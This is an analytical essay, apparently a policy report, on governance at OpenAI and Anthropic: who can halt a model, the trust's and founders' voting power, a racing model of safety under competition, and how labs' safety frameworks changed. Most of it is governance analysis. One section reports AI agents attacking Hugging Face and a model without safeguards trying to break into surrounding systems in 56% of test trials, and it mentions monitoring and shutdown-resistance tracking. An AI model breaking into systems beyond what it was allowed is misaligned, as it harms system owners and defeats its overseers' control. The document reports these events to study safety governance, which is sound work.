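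### If the committee orders a halt

Suppose OpenAI finishes a new model in the spring of 2027. It passes every test in the company's safety framework, and large customers are waiting for it. The SSC is still worried and orders a halt, but Altman objects.

Passing the tests doesn't help him, because clause 11 lets the committee halt a model even if it meets the thresholds. He might ask whether the committee voted properly. The voting rules are presumably in the unpublished 2024 resolution, so if the committee split, outsiders could not tell which side had won.

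Next he might argue that the worry is about product quality and falls outside the committee's authority. Clause 8 favors the committee, since it treats all the committee's official decisions as safety matters. But the right to approve or block the company's actions comes from the unpublished contract, which may or may not specify who settles disputes about its scope. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract.

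The dispute then goes to the company's nine directors, including Altman. They can consider the mission but not lost revenue or shareholders' returns. Management can argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay at the frontier so it can influence how AI develops, and that a long delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. A director could accept this argument in good faith, so competitive pressure can still affect the decision.

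Even so, the directors can't lift the halt. If they released the model without the committee's approval, the company would break its contract with the Foundation, which could replace all the directors.

Altman's best chance is therefore with the Foundation's board, because the SSC is one of its committees. The published documents don't make clear whether the full board can reverse an SSC decision. The board can apparently narrow the committee's authority if it gives the attorney general "advance notice". The memorandum doesn't set a number of days for that notice, whereas a change of control requires 21. It also doesn't protect committee members from being replaced. A majority of the board could perhaps appoint new members who see the model differently, as long as the committee's chair isn't on the company's board.

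Six of the 11 votes would probably be enough, and nine of the 11 members are also directors of the company. On the Foundation's board, they owe their duty to the mission and the public, but they would already have heard management's case as company directors. Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to keep the halt in place.

Investors could remove three of the company's directors, but they have no vote on the Foundation's board or its committee. They could still refuse to put in more money, and employees could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023 after losing their chief executive. Postponing a model would give employees much less reason to revolt, though a six-month halt just before a share sale might be different.

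The remaining check is the attorneys general. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter, but no clause requires anyone to tell him that the SSC ordered a halt or that the board reversed it. If he did find out, he could go to court in San Francisco. Jennings could act in Delaware for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her office identifies as "all of humanity". Unless a judge blocked the release at once, the court would probably be ruling on a model that customers had already used and rivals had overtaken.

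## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and investors?

Anthropic's outside investors can't overrule anyone. The founders can outvote them on most questions, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Whether the trust can overrule the founders is less clear. It can choose three of the seven directors on its own, one short of a majority. To appoint or remove a fourth, it needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they agree.

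### From a committee to a trust

Anthropic planned something like the trust from the start. Its 2021 funding documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. By then the company had rebuilt the committee as a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. It adds that directors answer to stockholders, even in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic therefore made the trust a stockholder with votes but no financial interest.

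Anthropic didn't expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business. It said the trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if that meant reaching the market second.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe its legal design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees ordinarily manage property for particular people, but Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a goal instead. Their goal is the same as the company's, so they have to weigh profit as well as the public interest. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission.

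A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could complain if the trustees neglected their job. Anthropic gave the right to enforce the trust to itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, though the trust is supposed to check the power of these same parties.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so the trustees can drop a colleague by not re-electing them.

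*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October: Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. Only Shah was among the original five. Another original trustee, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, which supports Zvi Mowshowitz's judgment that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

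The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees own no stake in the company, but one who hoped for a job there would have a reason not to annoy its managers. There is no sign that this influenced Cuéllar, but a mandatory waiting period between the two roles would remove the doubt.

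The trust's power over the board grew in steps. In 2023 it elected one of five directors. The 2024 charter let it elect a second that July and a third in November, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. By October 2026 the trust elected four of seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the charter then in force. Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi.

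But the trust had no working majority for much of 2026. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust still hadn't replaced him in early October. That left three directors on each side, and the charter gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties. During this time, Anthropic was preparing its share sale, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported the plan to give the founders extra votes.

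### Five classes of stock

The IPO brought a new set of shares, which Anthropic described on the cover of its October registration statement.

| Anthropic's stock | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Full |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
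| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the "Class T directors", a majority of the board, with limits on one seat | None |
| Class F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders set up | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | None |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock gives business partners a stake without a vote, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint the whole board. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's Class N stock on November 20, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Because those shares have no vote, any influence Broadcom has over Anthropic comes from its contracts. If Broadcom sells the shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they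 generally convert to Class A shares and gain a vote.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect do. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, has 9,410 restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the IPO price. Financial Express reported that a charitable fund he established also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. In 2023 Anthropic itself listed paying directors in shares among the practices that tie boards to stockholders' interests. The directors, who make the decisions, are therefore less independent than the trustees who elect them.

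### How seven people hold half the votes

New share sales can't cost Anthropic's founders their majority, because the charter recalculates the weight of their Class F share for each vote. If all the other shares together carry *V* votes, the Class F share carries

*V* × 0.501 / 0.499,

or slightly more than *V*. Anthropic has around 7.5 billion Class A shares, judging by the percentages that it gave for the founders' holdings. The single Class F share therefore carries a little over 7.5 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes as well. The founders' company paid $7 for it, according to Trading Center's *Azioni Anthropic, raccolta da 119,5 miliardi e controllo separato*.

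The founders also own ordinary stock. On September 30, 2026, they held about 1.70 billion Class A shares in nearly equal parts, counting certain options and shares still to vest. After selling some in the IPO, they had about 1.68 billion, or about 22% of Class A. Those shares add roughly 11% of the general votes to the 50.1% from the Class F share, for a total of about 61%.

The founders' share of the company's value is much smaller, because Class N shares have an equal claim on it. At the IPO price of $83, the seven founders' stock was worth about $139 billion, or around 9% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected, yet they can decide nearly every question that goes to stockholders. They have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Giving away that much of their stock would cut their stake to about 2% without changing their 50.1% of the vote.

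Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, so any four can usually direct all of its votes even if the other three object, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Some decisions need more than four. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Public investors can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders fail to form a majority, and even then the founders' own shares make up more than a fifth of Class A.

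This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX or Meta, where one person holds a majority. But some senior people are not members of Founder LLC, including Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021. Many people call him a co-founder, and Anthropic said this was "still fair", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

### The fourth director

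The prospectus describes the trust as electing a majority of the seven-member board, but the trust can fill only three of those four seats by itself. Stockholders elect another three directors, and the founders have most of the votes, so they can choose all three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

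Compared with the October board, the trust and investors both lost influence, and only the founders gained. The trust used to elect its fourth director alone, on loops's reading of the charter, and now needs the committee's agreement. Investors used to have a seat that only they could fill, but now they vote alongside founders who can always outvote them.

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose its board nominees. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because a single holder, the trust, can elect most of its directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore allows a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

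### If the trust wants to stop a release

Suppose that in 2027 the trustees believe Anthropic is about to release a model before its security is good enough. Dario Amodei disagrees.

The trustees can ask for the test results because, according to Morley and colleagues, their agreement with the company gives them a broad right to information. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. The trustees can then advise the board to wait, but unlike the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, they cannot order a halt themselves. They also cannot dismiss Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit found no such power in the new prospectus (*Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

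The board can do both, so the trustees need four of its votes. In early October their three directors were Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Narasimhan and Liddell also make up the board's safety and risk committee. All three directors would have to favor a delay. They must use their own judgment, and they owe duties to stockholders as well as to the company's purpose, so the trustees can't simply tell them how to vote. The trustees can replace a director who sides with management, but finding someone suitable may take a long time. Kreps's seat stayed empty more than twice as long as a leading model typically stays ahead.

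The three directors whom the founders elect would presumably vote to release the model. The seventh director then decides.

If that director votes with the trust's three, the board can delay the model by four votes to three, and it could replace Amodei if he refused. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't help them, because it doesn't apply to the directors the trust elects. They couldn't remove the seventh director by a stockholder vote either. The need for the committee's consent protects that director from both sides, so he or she may be the most independent person on the board.

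If the seventh director sides with management, the trust loses by the same margin. The trust can replace its own three directors at any time, but it would still have only three votes.

The seat could also be empty, which would suit the founders. A motion to delay the release would then fail on a three–three tie, and the company would go ahead. Before the IPO, the chief executive had a casting vote, which would also have let management win tied votes on matters that needed board approval. If that rule still applies, the founders could do better by rejecting every nominee than by accepting a compromise.

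Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point, because it can't make the directors' everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of them. No clash between the trust and the founders has become public, so the only evidence about who would win is the wording of the rules.

### Who can change the trust

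Winning a board vote might not settle a dispute, because other people can change the trust's powers. Morley and colleagues described three ways to do this in 2023. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also do so with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

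Anthropic called that last method a "failsafe", since an experiment might go wrong. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Critics thought the failsafe might leave the trust with no real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had neither shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked nor published the details.

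Two years later, the details were still hard to find. loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A second private document, the voting agreement, may limit whom the trust can appoint as directors. loops hoped that the IPO would make both documents public. The IPO made the new charter public, but it is unclear whether the trust agreement was released too. The size of the majority needed to override the trust is one of the most important details of the structure, because a trust that 60% of the votes can rewrite is far weaker than one that takes 90% to rewrite.

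The IPO also changed who could use an override. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Employees don't personally get richer when their pledged stock rises in value, so those with the most votes have given up some of their financial reason to weaken the trust. But they may still want their charities to receive more, they work for the founders, and many own other shares that they haven't pledged.

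OpenAI's staff had no vote in November 2023, but they got their chief executive back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and also vote. The trust would probably lose if they sided with the founders, but the founders could not remove it if the staff backed it. Employees therefore look more important to the trust's survival than the investors who bought stock in the IPO.

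The trust has lost its free choice of a fourth director. Under the 2023 rules, such a change needed either the trustees' agreement or a large majority of stockholders, and it isn't clear which happened. The trustees may have given up a vote that they might one day need, or stockholders may have already used the failsafe to override them.

### Is founder control a safeguard?

Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that its founders know the mission best and that other people might buy the company or pressure it into abandoning that mission. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reported that the company told investors the arrangement could block an unwanted merger or takeover bid. A hostile bidder who bought every share on the market would still have neither the Class F votes nor the trust's seats.

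The defense is less convincing when the founders are the danger. They may sincerely believe in safety, but each owns about $20 billion of stock, and they have worked together for years. An opinion column, NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, warned of groupthink, citing former employees who found the company's view of existential risk hard to contradict. Seven similar people might all make the same mistake. The trust exists to guard against this, but to do so it needs a director whom the founders have approved.

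The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks that the trust was watered down but that Anthropic's governance has not fundamentally changed. He is right that the trust is weaker, since it no longer fills four seats by itself. His second claim is fair for ordinary business, because the board still runs the company, the trust still stays out of daily decisions, and the founders were already in charge. But the trust needs the fourth vote to overrule the founders, so the change looks fundamental for a dispute over a dangerous model.

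After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, customers and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure and told TheWrap that it could. Under the old rules, four directors chosen by outsiders could have dismissed the chief executive. Now at least one of those four must be acceptable to the nominating committee. This makes a rash dismissal less likely and Israel's promise easier to believe, but it also makes it harder for a careful board to act.

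Investors have a different complaint. They supply the money and bear the losses, but Anthropic told them in the prospectus that Class A holders can't swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". They also can't dismiss a founder who runs the business badly. Anthropic warned them before they bought, though, so it is hard to say that anyone deceived them.

Their complaint matters to the public too. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings, but the company resisted them. Outside investors sometimes press for more caution about a danger that the people in charge would rather ignore. At Anthropic, they would have no more chance of winning a vote on it than they had at Meta, but they could take their concern to the trustees,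 an option Meta's shareholders didn't have.

Anthropic's trust has less formal power than the OpenAI Foundation but is more independent in practice. The Foundation can replace every director of OpenAI's company, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on that company's board. None of the trust's four trustees sits on Anthropic's board. An ideal arrangement would combine the Foundation's powers with the trust's separation from management, but neither company has offered that.

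### When the founders leave

The founders can lose their control. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

The two periods total 540 days, or about a year and a half, during which the remaining founders apparently keep the 50.1%. If only two were left, both would have to agree. If only one were left, that person might control the general vote alone, which the group of seven was supposed to prevent.

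After that, the trust would keep its board seats, and holders of Class A shares would elect the other directors and decide general questions. Mowshowitz says the employees' Class E shares would expire along with the Class F share, so the founders and staff could no longer combine to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. It would have far more power than it has today, but perhaps decades after the decisions it was created to influence.

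Public investors would gain real votes for the first time, but could change the board only slowly. Anthropic's directors would then be divided into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. The Standard notes that most large American companies have dropped this system and now elect all their directors every year, so that shareholders can react quickly to bad decisions. At Anthropic, a buyer with most of the Class A stock would have to win several annual elections to take all the seats open to stockholders, and would still not have a majority of the board.

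## Do safety promises hold under competition, and does legal form matter?

Competition has weakened the developers' strictest safety promises, those that would stop a company from building a model whatever its rivals did. The developers still test their models and publish their safety rules, and two of them slowed down for a few weeks in 2026. Legal form explains little of how their promises have changed. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body that guards the mission, yet both have loosened important promises since early 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta have no such body and have mostly added to their promises.

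### Why two cautious teams take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

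Three more numbers describe the race. The first is the number of teams, *n*. The second, *µ*, is the maximum capability a team can have. Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and *µ*, so when *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The third, *e*, is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

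Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety level *s* from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until both reach *s* = 0.5, where each expects 0.25. Neither goes further, because a cut to 0.4 would lower its expected payoff to 0.24. Each team still wins half the time, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

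The general rule comes from the same trade-off. A small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*, and beating a successful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With *µ* = 2, for instance, the two teams would take no risks at all.

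Risk also depends on what the teams know about each other. These are the chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In the model, a team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level *s* equal to its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the leader chooses *s* = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

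The model's public-knowledge case comes closest to describing today's frontier, where companies can see their positions in the rankings and most leads are narrow. But its percentages are not forecasts, because it models a single race to a finish line, while the real lead has changed hands 17 times. It also assumes that the first powerful AI decides the whole outcome, that every team understands the risk, and that precautions only slow a team down. In the model, customers don't pay for safety and the law doesn't require it. The direction of its results is more useful than the percentages, and it shows that more rivals, more enmity and smaller leads generally mean less safety.

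### Can a leader pull the others up?

Anthropic disputes the assumption that safety only slows a company down. It hoped that its safety rules would start a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Dario Amodei gives recruitment as an example in an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

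Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but thinks candidates may praise the practice partly to get the job. He also argues that a company could push others to raise their standards while in second place in the race to build more powerful AI.

If recruits and customers win back a share *b* of the speed a team loses to safety, the team's score in the model becomes *c* − (1 − *b*)*s*, and the teams settle at a safety level of *µ*/(*en*(1 − *b*)). In the first example, winning back a quarter of the lost speed cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 33%, and winning back half leads both teams to choose full safety. Anthropic's theory can therefore work even if safety slows the company on balance, but only if recruits and customers win back a good part of the lost speed.

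AI developers have copied safety practices from one another. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a developer's rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, although Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 2024, eight months later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that two of the company's internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped OpenAI decide which dangers to track.

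It is less clear that Anthropic caused the spread. OpenAI credits METR, a research group with no frontier model, with first proposing such policies. Governments also helped. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Publishing a framework is also fairly easy, so a better test is whether companies keep their promises once those promises start to constrain them.

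### Anthropic's promise to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic had an unconditional rule, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company had already relaxed some details. In October 2024 it lengthened the time between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it decided that the standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

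The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, ended the unconditional rule. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ greatly once AI can do the work of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic thinks a developer with such AI should be able to show that even the most capable governments couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its AI development, and published reports.

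Anthropic gave what its rivals might do as its main reason for withdrawing the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But Anthropic admits that no such situation has arisen yet.

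It also had other reasons. Its tests had become ambiguous because the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the security that the old policy called for might be impossible for a single company, since the research institute RAND considers its own highest level of protection currently out of reach.

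Two of the new promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. The leader in the racing model behaves similarly, because its caution depends on its lead. When leads last about seven weeks, this condition will seldom hold. Anthropic will also match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good safety case, but one secretive or careless rival would release it from that promise. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to the company.

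Anthropic added some checks in exchange. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. The board must consult the trust on changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that the company wouldn't keep. It also raises the concern that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that others had relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new version, told critics that making such specific commitments had been a mistake. He may be right about the details,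 since nobody in 2023 knew which tests would be informative. But Anthropic's central promise, to stop if it could not make a model safe, lasted less than two and a half years and never forced a long halt.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Two companies that both follow this last condition can't keep lowering their safeguards below each other's, but the least careful developer still sets the minimum that the others have to exceed.

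The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI formally tracks. The company reasoned, without mentioning rivals, that society as a whole had to deal with persuasive AI and that the danger didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to comply with California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The two overlap but differ on several important points.

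| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation of the public | Outside the framework | Included, but with no defined risk levels |
| Models at the most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable, and no explicit rule to halt development |
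| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" outsiders when it decides that a model needs deeper testing and this is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Models used only inside the company | Safeguards at the most dangerous level, and for some large internal uses below it | Covered in some cases |

Not For Private Gain (2026) calls OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* a watered-down version of its older Preparedness Framework and points out that only the newer document exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's law. The criticism is fair on halting development and outside testing. But the newer framework also covers much smaller disasters and brings back manipulation, a category OpenAI had dropped by choice. The law gave OpenAI a reason to restore it. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the stricter rules still exist,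 but the means of enforcing them are weaker.

### Additions at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind began tracking harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. In April 2026, DeepMind added earlier warning levels so that it would assess some dangers before they became critical. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also raised its security standard for models that people might misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

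The same month, Meta replaced its framework with one that it calls "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The original, from early 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta ever made a promise as strict as Anthropic's, so both had more room to improve. Google DeepMind hedged from early on, writing in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a test that is easier to pass once a rival has released something equally dangerous. California and the European Union have since begun to require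 all these companies to publish frameworks, which probably explains part of the convergence.

### OpenAI reaches its own stopping point

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level for hacking, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human help. The rule was first tested in August 2026, after OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, could do this. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level.

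After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company held back its largest run for longer but continued smaller runs under stricter rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and declared the safeguards sufficient. The company released the model two days later.

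Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI rated Astra before revising the framework and improvised the safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that its announcements did specify safeguards in some detail. But the point of writing a standard in advance is to set it before anyone has a finished model to sell, and OpenAI decided what Astra had to pass while customers and competitors were waiting for the model.

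OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it watches, a direct example of safety measures slowing a company down. In a test the company built around tasks like those that led to the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, so the pause can't explain all of it.

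### What Anthropic's six weeks achieved

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment haven't improved enough. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws.

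*Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the plan, and won't see the new start either. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes the schedule changed in some way.

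Six weeks is almost as long as the median leading model keeps its lead, so Anthropic could lose its position because of the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 6% of its length. Much of the reason is probably that Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and its rivals haven't stopped training.

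Investors didn't seem to treat the delay as a serious setback. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the reaction is hard to interpret because index funds were also due to buy them. An earlier decision is better evidence that Anthropic will give something up. Amodei says that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Even so, Anthropic topped a major ranking in mid-June, and nobody has yet seen it accept a delay that made it lose the lead for long.

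### Why Amodei wants a rule for everyone

Amodei concludes that voluntary restraint can't last. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote in November. The experience of his company, Anthropic, supports him, since it abandoned its promise to follow an unconditional rule for fear that others wouldn't follow one.

The racing model shows why a company might sincerely ask for a law that limits it. Each of the two teams expects a payoff of 0.5 if both maintain full safety, but only 0.25 if they compete freely. Both would therefore vote for a rule requiring full safety, but either team could gain a little by secretly breaking it, since cutting its safety level to 0.9 would raise its payoff to 0.54. A rule therefore needs inspectors as well as the companies' agreement, which is why Amodei's plan includes audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies.

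Inspection is the weak part of the plan so far. Mowshowitz suspects that companies could easily game a required risk report, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI each already write one framework for California's law and another for themselves. He also says the companies haven't given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might get ahead. The same problem arises in the racing model, where a rule that binds four of five teams leaves the fifth free to move faster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that merging teams or reducing the enmity between them would also lower the risk, but mergers would put power over AI in fewer hands.

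### Three companies without a guardian

Google bought DeepMind, then a London startup, in 2014. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind.

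DeepMind's leaders asked for protection after Google had bought the company and had no need to agree, whereas Anthropic's founders set up their trust while investors still wanted a stake.

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so the company's caution depends largely on what he believes, and he has played down the danger of runaway AI. Founder control protects a company from impatient investors, but the founder's own wish to win can still lead it to take risks.

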